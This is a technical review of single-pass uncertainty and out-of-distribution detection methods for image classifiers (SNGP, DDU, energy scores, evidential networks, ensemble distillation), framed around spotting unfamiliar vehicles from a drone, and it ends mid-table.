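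DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation) has a Gaussian-process output layer like SNGP, but uses inducing points instead of random features. These are a small set of learned points that stand in for the whole training set. DUE compares each new image only with these points. With 100 of them, the table of similarities between points has 10,000 entries, about a hundredth of the size of SNGP's covariance matrix. However, predictions far from the data may depend on where the points lie. Liu and colleagues saw this in their test with one input variable, although they say newer versions of the technique may correct it.

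Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) keeps the ordinary softmax layer. After training, the developer fits a Gaussian to each class's features, recording their average and how they vary together. A new image gets a low density, and so a high uncertainty score, if its features fit none of the Gaussians. Gillis and Trappenberg describe how this separates epistemic uncertainty, measured by density, from aleatoric uncertainty, measured by softmax entropy. An image of a truck that could equally be a carrier should have high entropy, while an image of a harvester should have low density if no training class resembles it.

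DDU can need more memory than the other methods. With 2,048 features, each class's covariance matrix has 4.2 million entries and takes 16.8 megabytes at 32 bits per entry. Ten classes take 168 megabytes, more than the 100 megabytes ResNet-50 itself takes. With 512 features, ten classes need only about 10 megabytes. DDU with 2,048 features also needs at least 2,049 images of each class, because with fewer the covariance matrix has no inverse and the developer has to add a correction.

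DDU performs poorly on degraded images of familiar objects. Postels and colleagues tested how well each method's uncertainty score separated correct predictions from incorrect ones on images with noise, blur and other corruptions. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.83 for SNGP, 0.78 for plain softmax entropy, 0.77 for DUQ and 0.67 for DDU. They also trained networks on midday scenes in a driving simulator, then tested them with a lower sun and rain. DDU's AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, while softmax entropy and SNGP both scored 0.85.

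This is likely because a dark scene can produce unusual features even when the label is right. Every truck may then look unfamiliar at dusk, which would raise the false-alarm rate. An evaluator should measure that rate on familiar objects in poor light and bad weather, as well as in conditions like those in the training images.

### Scores that need no retraining

A developer can also compute an uncertainty score from a finished network without changing it. The simplest score is one minus the highest softmax share. The energy score is minus the natural logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit, and higher values suggest an unfamiliar object. It uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. If the first logit is for trucks, logits of 6, 1 and 0 and logits of 1, −4 and −5 both give a truck share of 99 percent, but their energies are −6.0 and −1.0.

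Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from the nearest class centre, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5, a departure of 5 from the centre adds 25 to the squared distance in the first but only 1 in the second. The method resembles DDU but usually shares one covariance matrix among all classes. With 512 features, that matrix takes about 1 megabyte.

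A nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to one of the closest training images. It makes no assumption about the shape of the classes but requires storing features for the whole training set. For 45,000 images with 512 features each, storage takes 92 megabytes at 32 bits per feature.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compared these scores on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images were house numbers, 50 classes from CIFAR-100 with no direct counterpart in CIFAR-10, and random noise. The table gives the AUROC.

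| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 |
| Energy | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.948 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 |
| Ray's multi-scale method | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 |

Energy did better than softmax on two of the three tests and worse on the third, so a developer cannot assume it is an improvement. The low Mahalanobis scores may come from how Ray applied the method. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the method's performance varies greatly between networks because the length of the feature vector varies more than the method assumes. Scaling every feature vector to the same length improved results consistently across 44 models. This step adds very little computation, so an evaluator should ask whether a developer who rejected Mahalanobis distance had tried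 it.

Ray's own method includes this scaling. It also combines features from an early stage of the network, which respond to texture, with features from the last stage, which respond more to the type of object. A small extra network then merges the Mahalanobis distance with two other signals.

The comparison favours Ray's method in two ways. Its recognition network was 93 percent accurate, compared with 87 percent for the one behind the other four scores. Ray also trained the small extra network on house numbers and noise, two of the three kinds of test image. Training on house numbers may matter less than it seems, because a version trained without them still scored 0.922 on them. But even that version needed a new recognition network, so a developer cannot simply add the method to a finished model.

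Ray also tested a training technique that pulls each class's features closer together. It raised accuracy slightly but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. This drop is consistent with the idea that squeezing features together makes unfamiliar objects harder to detect, but the evidence is weak because the average AUROC with the technique had a standard deviation of 0.0085 across five training runs.

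*SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) compares one layer with the next instead of comparing features with class centres. It attaches small predictors at two points in a network. Each predictor takes a compressed version of one layer's output and estimates the mean and spread of the next layer's output. The score is the squared prediction error, measured relative to the expected spread and averaged over the layer. The error should be small for a familiar truck but may be larger for an unfamiliar object. The predictors need training, but the developer can train them without altering the main network.

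The SNAP-UQ paper tested its method with 8-bit arithmetic on microcontrollers. On the smaller one, a CIFAR-10 network with SNAP-UQ used 158 kilobytes of flash, and each image took 178 milliseconds and 6.4 millijoules. The plain network used 180 kilobytes, 260 milliseconds and 9.5 millijoules. Adding predictors cannot by itself make a network smaller and faster, so the difference probably comes from how the two programs were compiled. The paper's estimate of less than 2 percent extra arithmetic is a better guide to SNAP-UQ's overhead.

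Memory use depends on the size of the predictors. A predictor that compresses a layer to 32 numbers and predicts 256 outputs takes about 17 kilobytes at 8-bit precision. One with 128 numbers and 512 outputs, the top of the range that Lamaakal and colleagues suggest, takes 132 kilobytes, about half the flash memory of a 256-kilobyte chip.

On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, Lamaakal and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94 for SNAP-UQ and 0.88 for the plain network. The detection results need checking because the table that reports them seems to contain errors. Every competing method has identical scores on two different speech tests, and the plain network scores 0.07 on one test with digits, far worse than guessing.

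### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates the evidence for each class in one pass. It adds 1 to each class's evidence and divides by the total to get the class probabilities. The uncertainty score is the number of classes divided by the same total. With evidence of 27, 0 and 0 for truck, tank and carrier, the total is 30, the truck probability is 93 percent and the uncertainty is 0.1. Evidence of 9 for each class also gives 0.1, but the equal probabilities indicate an ambiguous image. No evidence for any class gives an uncertainty of 1. Researchers dispute whether this score reflects missing knowledge, because training images are labelled with the class but not with the right amount of evidence. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, argue that the score is relative, not absolute, so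 it may rank images without showing how much knowledge the model lacks. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) cites a proof that the usual training losses are lowest when the network assigns complete certainty to its class probabilities, but it also cites a view of the method as a useful heuristic. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), which is also critical of the method, says that errors in the proofs invalidate some of the main arguments in an earlier critique. Gillis and Trappenberg report that basic evidential networks tend to be overconfident on inputs very unlike the training data. In Ray's tests, the evidential network had a lower AUROC than plain softmax on house numbers and the CIFAR-100 classes, and its accuracy was 82 percent, compared with 87 percent for softmax.

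### Network design, tuning and 8-bit conversion

Spectral normalization prevents feature collapse only in networks with residual connections. In a plain chain of layers, it limits how much each layer stretches distances but does not stop a layer from shrinking them to zero. Small networks often have residual connections around only some of their layers, so the other layers can still shrink distances to zero. For vision transformers, *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) offers a normalized output layer that works with different designs, but the method limits only stretching, not shrinking, and only in that layer.

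The choice also depends on what the developer can change. Spectral normalization acts throughout training, as *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes, so adding it to a finished network means retraining. An integrator who receives a compiled model from a supplier may have fewer options, because some compiled models output only labels and confidence scores, not the logits needed to compute energy or the features needed for Mahalanobis distance.

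Stronger regularization, meaning a tighter constraint on distances, does not reliably improve uncertainty estimates. Postels and colleagues trained digit-reading networks at a range of regularization strengths and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. They found no clear benefit from a stronger constraint for SNGP, DUQ or DDU. Only MIR, which trains a network to keep enough information to reconstruct its input, clearly improved with stronger regularization.

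They suspect the cause is that these methods measure distance by comparing images pixel by pixel. Moving a truck slightly can change thousands of pixels, while a new model of the same truck may differ in far fewer. A network can therefore preserve pixel distances well and still place an unfamiliar vehicle close to a familiar one that it resembles. The developer should test several strengths on unfamiliar vehicles, because a setting chosen for accuracy on familiar vehicles may not be the best for detecting unfamiliar ones.

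Conversion to 8-bit numbers can make the scores worse even when accuracy drops only slightly. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), conversion cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.0 to 66.5 percent. A wider version of the network lost only 1 to 2 points of accuracy, but a measure of how well its scores separated the classes fell by 8 percent. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025), conversion helped models that combine images and language when it reduced accuracy by no more than 2 percent. The gap between their average confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images widened from 1.29 to 1.53, although cruder conversion made the two groups overlap more.

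Neither result shows what would happen to SNGP, whose similarity measure is sensitive to small shifts in the features. Suppose 2,048 features each range from 0 to 10, and 8-bit numbers divide this range into 255 steps. Rounding then moves a typical feature vector by about 0.5, and the similarity between an image's rounded and original features is about 0.88 instead of 1. Without retraining, the developer can allow for this by running the training images through the converted network and rebuilding the covariance matrix from the rounded features. The matrix is safer at 32 bits, because familiar objects have small variances, and rounding errors across a million entries could swamp them or even make a variance negative.

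## Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation also needs only one forward pass per image onboard, but the network learns to estimate uncertainty from an ensemble. The developer trains the ensemble (the teacher) on a workstation, then trains a single network (the student) to reproduce its outputs. Only the student goes on the platform. For the larger depth network that Sudhakar and colleagues measured, a student the size of one ensemble member would take about 27 milliseconds per image, compared with 279 for the ten-member ensemble. An evaluator has to measure how much of the ensemble's ability to detect unfamiliar objects the student keeps.

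### Copying the average

In ordinary distillation, the student learns to match the members' average prediction p̄. If the student predicts q, the loss for one image is

loss = −Σ p̄(k) ln q(k), summed over the classes k.

The loss is lowest when q equals p̄. During training, developers usually divide the teacher's and student's logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. Logits of 6, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 99 percent at T = 1 but 66 percent at T = 4, so a higher temperature shows the student more of how the teacher ranks the other classes.

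Averaging the ensemble members' predictions removes the information about why the ensemble is uncertain. The average is 50/50 when every member predicts 50/50 for a truck in smoke, and also when half the members confidently predict one class for a combine harvester and half confidently predict the other. A student network that reproduces the average perfectly gives the same output in both cases, so an uncertainty threshold low enough to flag the harvester also flags the truck.

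Such a student may detect unfamiliar objects less well than a network trained without a teacher. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) reports this result in four of six tests on photographs. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025) reports a small gain. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, the student's AUROC was 0.911, compared with 0.894 for an ordinary network.

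### Fitting a distribution to the members

Malinin and colleagues trained the student to reproduce the spread of the members' predictions as well as their average. Their student outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is. It has one positive number α per class, which the student computes from its logits z:

α_k = exp(z_k), and α_0 = α_1 + … + α_K.

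The average prediction is α_k / α_0, the same as softmax would give. A larger total α_0 means that the members' predictions would lie closer together.

For each training image, the developer records the probabilities p_m from all M members. The loss is the negative logarithm of the density that the student's Dirichlet gives to those predictions:

loss = Σ_k ln Γ(α_k) − ln Γ(α_0) − (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k (α_k − 1) ln p_m(k).

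Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers other than whole ones. After training, the disagreement score follows directly from the outputs of one pass:

disagreement = H(α/α_0) + Σ_k (α_k/α_0) × [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α_0 + 1)],

where H is entropy and ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. Suppose the student outputs α values of 50 and 50 for truck and carrier. The average is 50/50 and the disagreement is 0.005 nats, which indicates an ambiguous image. With values of 0.1 and 0.1 the average is still 50/50, but the disagreement is 0.56. The student needs no more outputs than an ordinary classifier, and the extra arithmetic is a few function evaluations per class.

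Training this student is harder than ordinary distillation. At the start, the members' predictions put nearly all the probability on one class, while the student's distribution is centred on equal probabilities for all classes, so the two hardly overlap. Malinin and colleagues started at a high temperature and lowered it to 1 during training, which they found essential. Wang and colleagues' student reached 75 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a simpler training schedule and 91 percent with one like the original. The loss can also be unstable with many classes. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) addresses this by first fitting a Dirichlet to the members' predictions and then training the student to match it.

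Malinin and colleagues tested their method with an ensemble of 100 networks as the teacher. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. LSUN, a set of scene photographs, served only as unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC, computed from disagreement for the ensemble and the Dirichlet students and from entropy for the other two. The last column is for a student also trained on the ensemble's predictions for auxiliary images from outside the familiar classes.

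| Familiar; unfamiliar | Ordinary network | Ensemble | Average-only student | Dirichlet student | Dirichlet student with auxiliary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10; LSUN | 0.913 | 0.944 | 0.890 | 0.922 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10; TinyImageNet | 0.889 | 0.914 | 0.869 | 0.888 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100; LSUN | 0.756 | 0.884 | 0.738 | 0.838 | 0.865 |
| CIFAR-100; TinyImageNet | 0.705 | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.772 | 0.805 |
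| TinyImageNet; LSUN | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.687 | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| TinyImageNet; CIFAR-100 | 0.717 | 0.788 | 0.731 | 0.767 | 0.753 |

Without auxiliary images, the student trained on CIFAR-100 recovered about 60 percent of the ensemble's advantage over an ordinary network. The student trained on CIFAR-10 recovered about 30 percent of that advantage on LSUN and none on TinyImageNet.

The student's uncertainty estimates for unfamiliar images also tended to be higher than the ensemble's. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the members' predictions may form several clusters or a crescent, which a Dirichlet distribution cannot represent, so the student's distribution becomes too wide. The higher estimates did not seem to harm the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images by uncertainty, but a threshold chosen for the ensemble will not suit the student.

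### One head per member

*Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) assumes no shape for the distribution. Its student has a shared body and one head for each member of the teacher. Each head learns to copy its own member by minimizing the divergence between them, averaged over all the pairs. Training starts with one head that copies the ensemble's average. The developer then duplicates this head for every member and continues training. At run time, the computer applies the ordinary disagreement formula to the heads' outputs.

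For CIFAR-10, the teacher had 50 small residual networks, and each of Hydra's heads repeated the last residual block. Hydra needed 13 percent of the ensemble's arithmetic and 29 percent of its weights. That is still 6.7 times the arithmetic of a single network and 14 times the weights, because Hydra had 50 heads. With five heads of the same size, it would need about 1.5 times the arithmetic of one network and twice the weights.

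Hydra's heads disagreed much less than the ensemble members they copied. On CIFAR-10 test images, the average disagreement was 0.106 for the ensemble, 0.028 for a Dirichlet student and 0.007 for Hydra. On house numbers, the average gap between the student's disagreement and the ensemble's was 0.36 for Hydra and 0.39 for the Dirichlet student. Tran and colleagues report no AUROC. A gap that large could leave detection intact if the student scaled all the scores down by the same factor, or ruin it if the student scaled them unevenly.

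*Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation* (2022) criticizes Hydra for training in several stages. It proposes a version that aims to avoid this and adds a term to the loss to encourage the heads to differ.

### Dropout teachers and newer students

The teacher can also be a single network with dropout, whose repeated passes replace the ensemble members, which avoids training several networks. *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a series of about 100,000 networks sampled from a Bayesian posterior as its teacher. Storing them all is not feasible, so the method trains the student during sampling.

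A student that copies a dropout teacher also copies its weaknesses. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the disagreement between ten dropout passes was barely better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar objects, with an AUROC of 0.514 on house numbers, while the entropy of the passes' average prediction reached 0.891. Even a student that reproduced this disagreement perfectly could not use it to detect such objects reliably.

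Wang and colleagues' own student outputs a range of probabilities for each class. If the teacher's five members give "truck" probabilities from 1 to 99 percent, the target width for that range is 0.98. With K classes, the student has 2K + 1 outputs: a probability and a width for each class, and one number that places the ranges around the probabilities. The loss adds the squared errors in the widths and in that last number to the ordinary distillation loss. The uncertainty score is the highest entropy the ranges allow minus the lowest. Finding these two values takes a small optimization for each image, which Wang and colleagues say adds little overhead for up to ten classes.

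The ranges are also very sensitive to poor image quality. Wang and colleagues treated CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions as unfamiliar and reported an AUROC of 0.965 for detecting them. In military use, the same sensitivity might cause frequent false alarms on familiar vehicles in bad weather.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* that small students lose variation because small networks differ less from one another than large ones. Their student computes an average set of logits and a set of factors in one pass. Multiplying the factors by random numbers and adding the result to the average gives a new simulated ensemble member, so the student can produce many members without repeating the pass. On CIFAR-100, the calibration error was 9.5 percent for this student, 12.7 percent for Hydra and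 1.4 percent for the teacher. A Dirichlet student had a lower calibration error of 7.4 percent, but its accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 80 percent for Park and colleagues' student.

Some recent variants are for language models. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proposes a method that estimated the target model's uncertainty with a typical error of 0.20, compared with 0.30 to 0.32 for four other distillation methods. But its scores ranked inputs no better than those of the best of the four. AUROC depends only on ranking, so matching the teacher's scores more closely does not necessarily improve detection.

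The table compares the main methods. The BatchEnsemble student learns from deliberately altered images, and the last row comes from a study of network traffic.

| Student | Members in teacher | Familiar; unfamiliar | Teacher AUROC | Student AUROC | Student's cost relative to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet | 100 | CIFAR-100; LSUN | 0.884 | 0.838 | 1% of arithmetic |
| Hydra | 50 | CIFAR-10; house numbers | – | – | 13% of arithmetic, 29% of weights |
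| Probability ranges | 5 | CIFAR-10; house numbers | 0.900 | 0.936 | 20% of running time |
| BatchEnsemble | 4 | CIFAR-100; house numbers | – | – | 25% of weights, similar arithmetic |
| Dirichlet, network traffic | 5 | 102 web services; 19 others | 0.836 | 0.742 | 1% of weights, about 3% of running time |

A student network the size of one ensemble member needs 80 percent less arithmetic than a five-member ensemble. The reduction looks greater with a larger teacher ensemble, but no small platform would run 100 networks.

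### When a student beats its teacher

The student with probability ranges detected house numbers better than its teacher, so it cannot have copied the extra ability from the teacher. Part of the difference may come from the choice of uncertainty score, since the teacher reached 0.900 with ordinary disagreement but 0.915 with entropy. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports a student that outperformed its teacher, and attributes the gain to side effects of training, such as early stopping or the smoothing effect of a Dirichlet output. If so, a developer might get the same gain without an ensemble.

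Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, compared distilled students with identical networks trained without a teacher. The networks had to recognize web services from encrypted traffic and detect services absent from training. Abbasi registered the main hypotheses before seeing any test results. With the energy score, the AUROC was 0.836 for the five-member teacher, 0.835 for the network trained without a teacher and 0.834 for an ordinary student distilled at a temperature of 1. The Dirichlet student had the lowest AUROC, 0.742, but reached 0.835 when scored by its highest softmax probability.

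The student copied traits specific to its teacher at a temperature of 4, but not at a temperature of 1, which gave the best accuracy. Those traits included the teacher's weakness on near unfamiliar services, where the AUROC was 0.846 for the network trained without a teacher, 0.805 for the teacher and 0.788 for the distilled student.

With the energy score, the teacher had almost no advantage over the small network trained without a teacher. Abbasi therefore added an exploratory test with a feature-based score, in which the teacher's AUROC was 0.073 higher than that network's. The student distilled at a temperature of 4 recovered most of that advantage, but label smoothing, which trains a network on slightly softened labels and needs no teacher, recovered more. These tests used network traffic, which is very different from military imagery, so the numbers may not carry over, but the comparison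 is easy to repeat. An evaluator should ask for results from the same small network trained without a teacher, with and without label smoothing.

### Why disagreement is missing from the training data

A student learns about disagreement among the ensemble's members only from the images on which it is shown their predictions, and these are usually the images the members trained on. Large networks fit their training images almost perfectly, so the members give nearly the same answers on them, and the student learns from nearly every example that the members agree. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with eight networks whose predictions on CIFAR-10 training images are nearly identical. On test images, the members of a similar ensemble disagreed much more.

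Neither the ensemble nor the student was trained on images of harvesters. But each ensemble member extrapolates separately, and the ensemble's score measures how much their answers differ. The student learns to predict that difference from images on which it was almost always close to zero. None of those images show a harvester, so the loss does not penalize the student for predicting low disagreement on one.

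Malinin and colleagues saw this failure in a test on two-dimensional data forming three interlocking spirals. The student matched the ensemble near the spirals, but farther away it predicted low disagreement in patches where it should have been uncertain. A vehicle whose features fell in such a patch would be treated as familiar.

Park and colleagues derived a limit on the error of their student, which holds if the outputs change smoothly with the input:

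error at a new input ≤ error at the nearest distillation input + C × distance between them,

where C is a constant. The limit grows with distance, so it guarantees little for an object unlike all the distillation images. It does not prove that the student will fail there, only that good results near the training data are no assurance.

However, the Dirichlet student recovered part of the ensemble's advantage without seeing any unfamiliar images. This is probably because the members still disagree somewhat on difficult training images, and unfamiliar images can share features with those. That would fit the better recovery on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. The members may disagree less on a military dataset with a few well-photographed vehicle types, leaving the student less to learn from.

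### Showing the student more disagreement

The simplest remedy is to distil on images that the members did not train on. Park and colleagues recommend validation images for this reason. But this leaves fewer images for training the members, which matters when images of a vehicle are scarce.

Another remedy is to alter the training images so that the members disagree. Nam and colleagues found that random noise had almost no effect on the members' disagreement, so they chose the alterations deliberately:

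1. Pick one member of the teacher at random, and draw a random weight for each class.
2. Calculate which small change to the pixels would most increase the weighted sum of that member's outputs.
3. Apply the change, and train each part of the student to match its own member on the altered image.

Their students were BatchEnsembles, which share most of their weights. In predicting familiar classes on CIFAR-100, a four-member student was equivalent to a deep ensemble of 1.6 networks when trained on unaltered images and 3.3 when trained with the altered ones. On unfamiliar images of house numbers, the student trained with altered images had an average entropy of 2.07, close to the teacher's 2.09. Like any BatchEnsemble, it saves memory but little arithmetic. A much smaller student gained less, and Nam and colleagues note that a student's capacity limits how much the method can improve it. *Improving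 Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation* (2022) refined the method by choosing alterations that produce images on which the teacher's members disagree but the student's do not yet.

These alterations are too small to see, so an altered truck still looks like a truck. From the altered images, the student learns how the ensemble members differ close to the trained classes. This may help with another type of truck, but the images include no harvesters or boats.

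Auxiliary images can provide such examples. They need no labels, because the ensemble's predictions serve as the targets. A developer could use recorded flights over farms, roads and harbours. In the tests by Malinin and colleagues, auxiliary images brought the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 students close to the ensemble, but they did not help the TinyImageNet student. Its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.753 with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar images, although the auxiliary images came from CIFAR-10, which is similar to CIFAR-100.

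The same experiments suggest that training on auxiliary images can worsen detection when the real unfamiliar object resembles none of them. Malinin and colleagues also trained a Dirichlet network, without a teacher, to be as uncertain as possible about every auxiliary image, all of which came from CIFAR-10. With TinyImageNet as the familiar images, its AUROC was 1.000 on CIFAR-100 but only 0.595 on LSUN scenes, lower than an ordinary network's 0.675. It had learned to recognize images like the auxiliary ones. The distilled student, which copied the ensemble's predictions on the same auxiliary images, scored 0.703 on LSUN. Distillation avoided the drop, but in this case the auxiliary images did not improve the student's performance on LSUN.

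Testing the student only on the kinds of objects in the auxiliary images reveals little about how it handles other objects. If the developer distilled with images of tractors and buses, the evaluator should test the student on images of harvesters and boats, and run the teacher on the same images on a workstation. If the student stays close to the teacher on tractors and buses but differs widely on harvesters and boats, it has learned little beyond the auxiliary set.

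### Training cost and new target classes

Distillation moves most of the computation to training. Wang and colleagues report that one pass through the training images took 130 seconds for a single network, so about 650 for a teacher of five, and 660 for the student. If all the networks train for the same number of passes, the whole process takes about ten times as long as training one ordinary network. A larger teacher may not be worth the extra training time. When Wang and colleagues increased the ensemble from 5 members to as many as 30, the teacher's detection improved steadily, but the student's showed no clear trend.

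This cost returns whenever the list of targets changes. Suppose intelligence staff identify a new armoured vehicle and the user wants the drone to recognize it by name. The teacher's members have no output for the new class, so the developer has to:

- retrain every member of the teacher with images of the new vehicle
- run the new teacher on all the distillation images, including any auxiliary ones, to replace the old predictions
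- train a new student, convert it for the onboard chip and choose a new threshold

The developer also has to keep the teacher and its training data for as long as the system is in service. A buyer who receives only the student can run it but cannot repeat the distillation. To add the vehicle, the buyer would have to return to the supplier or train a new ensemble from scratch.

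## What detection of unfamiliar objects is lost

How much detection is lost by dropping repeated passes depends on the sensor's input. SNGP, which uses a single pass, can match or beat a deep ensemble at detecting objects very different from its training data. It does slightly worse on unfamiliar objects that resemble the training data, and it is also worse at telling right labels from wrong ones when the image is noisy or blurred. Most of the evidence comes from small photographs of animals, vehicles and house numbers, so an evaluator should use it to decide what to test, but should not expect the same scores from a thermal camera.

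### Far and near unfamiliar images

In the most direct comparison, Liu and colleagues tested one residual network design as a plain model, as SNGP, as a ten-member ensemble and with ten dropout passes. The far images were house numbers. The near images came from CIFAR-100 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and vice versa. The table gives the AUROC, computed from the highest softmax probability and averaged over ten training runs.

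| Method | Passes per image | CIFAR-10: far | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-100: far | CIFAR-100: near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1 | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| SNGP | 1 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Dropout | 10 | 0.934 | 0.903 | 0.800 | 0.797 |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | 10 | 0.967 | 0.920 | 0.838 | 0.819 |

SNGP beat the ensemble on far images and trailed it on near ones, whichever dataset the networks trained on. With CIFAR-10 training, SNGP ranked 98 out of 1,000 pairs of one familiar and one near unfamiliar image the wrong way round, compared with 86 for the ensemble. This deficit is small but probably real, because the near scores varied by no more than 0.003 between training runs. SNGP's lead on far images is less certain with CIFAR-100, where its score varied by 0.019.

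On unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, SNGP achieved about 40 percent of the ensemble's improvement over the plain network for CIFAR-10 and about 15 percent for CIFAR-100. Dropout needed ten passes to match SNGP on these images. On images less like the training data, dropout did worse than SNGP for both datasets and worse than the plain network for one.

AUROC is the fraction of familiar-unfamiliar pairs that a method ranks correctly, so the score for a mixture of near and far objects is the weighted average of the two separate scores. An evaluator can therefore calculate which method scores higher for an expected mixture. The ensemble scores higher when near objects make up more than 52 percent of the unfamiliar ones using the CIFAR-10 figures, or more than 68 percent using the CIFAR-100 figures. On a road where most unfamiliar vehicles are some kind of truck or car, the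 near share could easily exceed both thresholds.

The crescent-shaped clusters described earlier suggest why the methods differ. An ensemble is most uncertain near the boundary between classes, where its members' predictions differ most. If the network was trained only on cars and trucks, a pickup may well fall near that boundary. The pickup's features are also close to the training data, so a distance-based score rises little. A house number may be far from every photograph of an animal or vehicle without being near a boundary, which favours a distance-based method such as SNGP.

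A developer may be able to close the gap on near images during training, without adding computation on the platform. Liu and colleagues trained the plain network with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each training image. On CIFAR-10, its near score rose from 0.893 to 0.923, above the ten-member ensemble's 0.914, and its far score rose to 0.958. On CIFAR-100, its near score reached only 0.798, well short of the ensemble. Another single-pass method, IsoMax+, classifies by distance to a learned example of each class. It also beat the ensemble on near images with CIFAR-10 (0.918) but fell below the plain network with CIFAR-100 (0.786). Neither method is consistent enough across the two datasets to rely on without a test. Still, an ensemble's advantage over a plainly trained network may not hold against a better-trained one.

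SNGP and the ensemble were almost level on the two tasks described earlier. SNGP scored 0.969 on the chatbot task and 0.672 on the DNA task, and the ensemble scored 0.964 and 0.671. The DNA results are sobering because the task resembles a real deployment. The network trained on ten known classes of bacteria and had to reject 60 others that were discovered later. New species are often close relatives of old ones, and no method reached 0.69.

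### Why look-alike vehicles matter most

A missed flag does the most harm when an unfamiliar object closely resembles those the network was trained on. If a network trained on military trucks labels a fishing boat "truck", a person who checks the image will see the mistake at once. But both the network and the person could mistake a civilian lorry for an army truck with the same chassis. They could also misidentify an ambulance built on a personnel carrier, or a new variant of a vehicle that both sides operate.

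Distance also makes unfamiliar objects look more like familiar ones. Suppose a truck is 8 metres long and covers 32 pixels, so each pixel spans 25 centimetres. A half-metre feature that distinguishes it from another truck then covers two pixels, and only one at twice the range. The MSTAR radar tests mentioned earlier posed a similar difficulty, since the network had to reject armoured vehicles of about the same size as those it was trained on.

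Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, studied objects that are outside the list of classes but close enough to one of them that the classifier accepts them with high confidence. They found this problem across methods that compare one score with one threshold, including recent methods that need no retraining. A stronger feature extractor could make the problem worse, plausibly because a network that has learned to recognize trucks from any angle and in any colour has also learned to ignore many of the details that set an unfamiliar truck apart.

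Their own method tests whether there is enough evidence for the class the network predicted. It combines evidence specific to that class with a measure of what the known classes as a whole fail to explain, using only familiar images to set the balance between them. In tests on bird species, aircraft variants and difficult ImageNet classes, it substantially reduced confident false acceptances while rejecting the same share of known images. The aircraft test is probably the closest to a military task, because variants of one aircraft can differ in little more than length.

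*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance scores detect far images easily but perform worse on near ones, and traces part of the drop to unusual training images. The features of such images can lie closer to near unfamiliar images than to ordinary familiar ones. For example, a training image of a truck half-buried in snow might sit in an otherwise empty part of the feature space and make an unfamiliar vehicle that lands nearby look familiar. Removing or correcting a few odd training images could therefore help a nearest-neighbour score more than changing the method. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also found that Mahalanobis distance performed poorly on near images, while simple scores from the network's outputs were competitive on near images but poor on far ones.

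Repeated passes through a network can still miss unfamiliar objects. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) estimates uncertainty by slightly altering a network's parameters and measuring how the prediction changes. It warns that this may fail when an unknown input closely resembles a known class, because the prediction may not change enough to tell the two apart. It adds a second detection stage for these cases.

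### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later studies broadly support the ensemble on near images but disagree about far ones. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, compared a five-member ensemble with scores from a single ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10. The near images came from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far ones were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ReAct, in the second row, limits unusually large feature values before computing the energy score.

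| Method | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Near error rate | Far error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, one pass | 0.880 | 0.933 | 66% | 38% |
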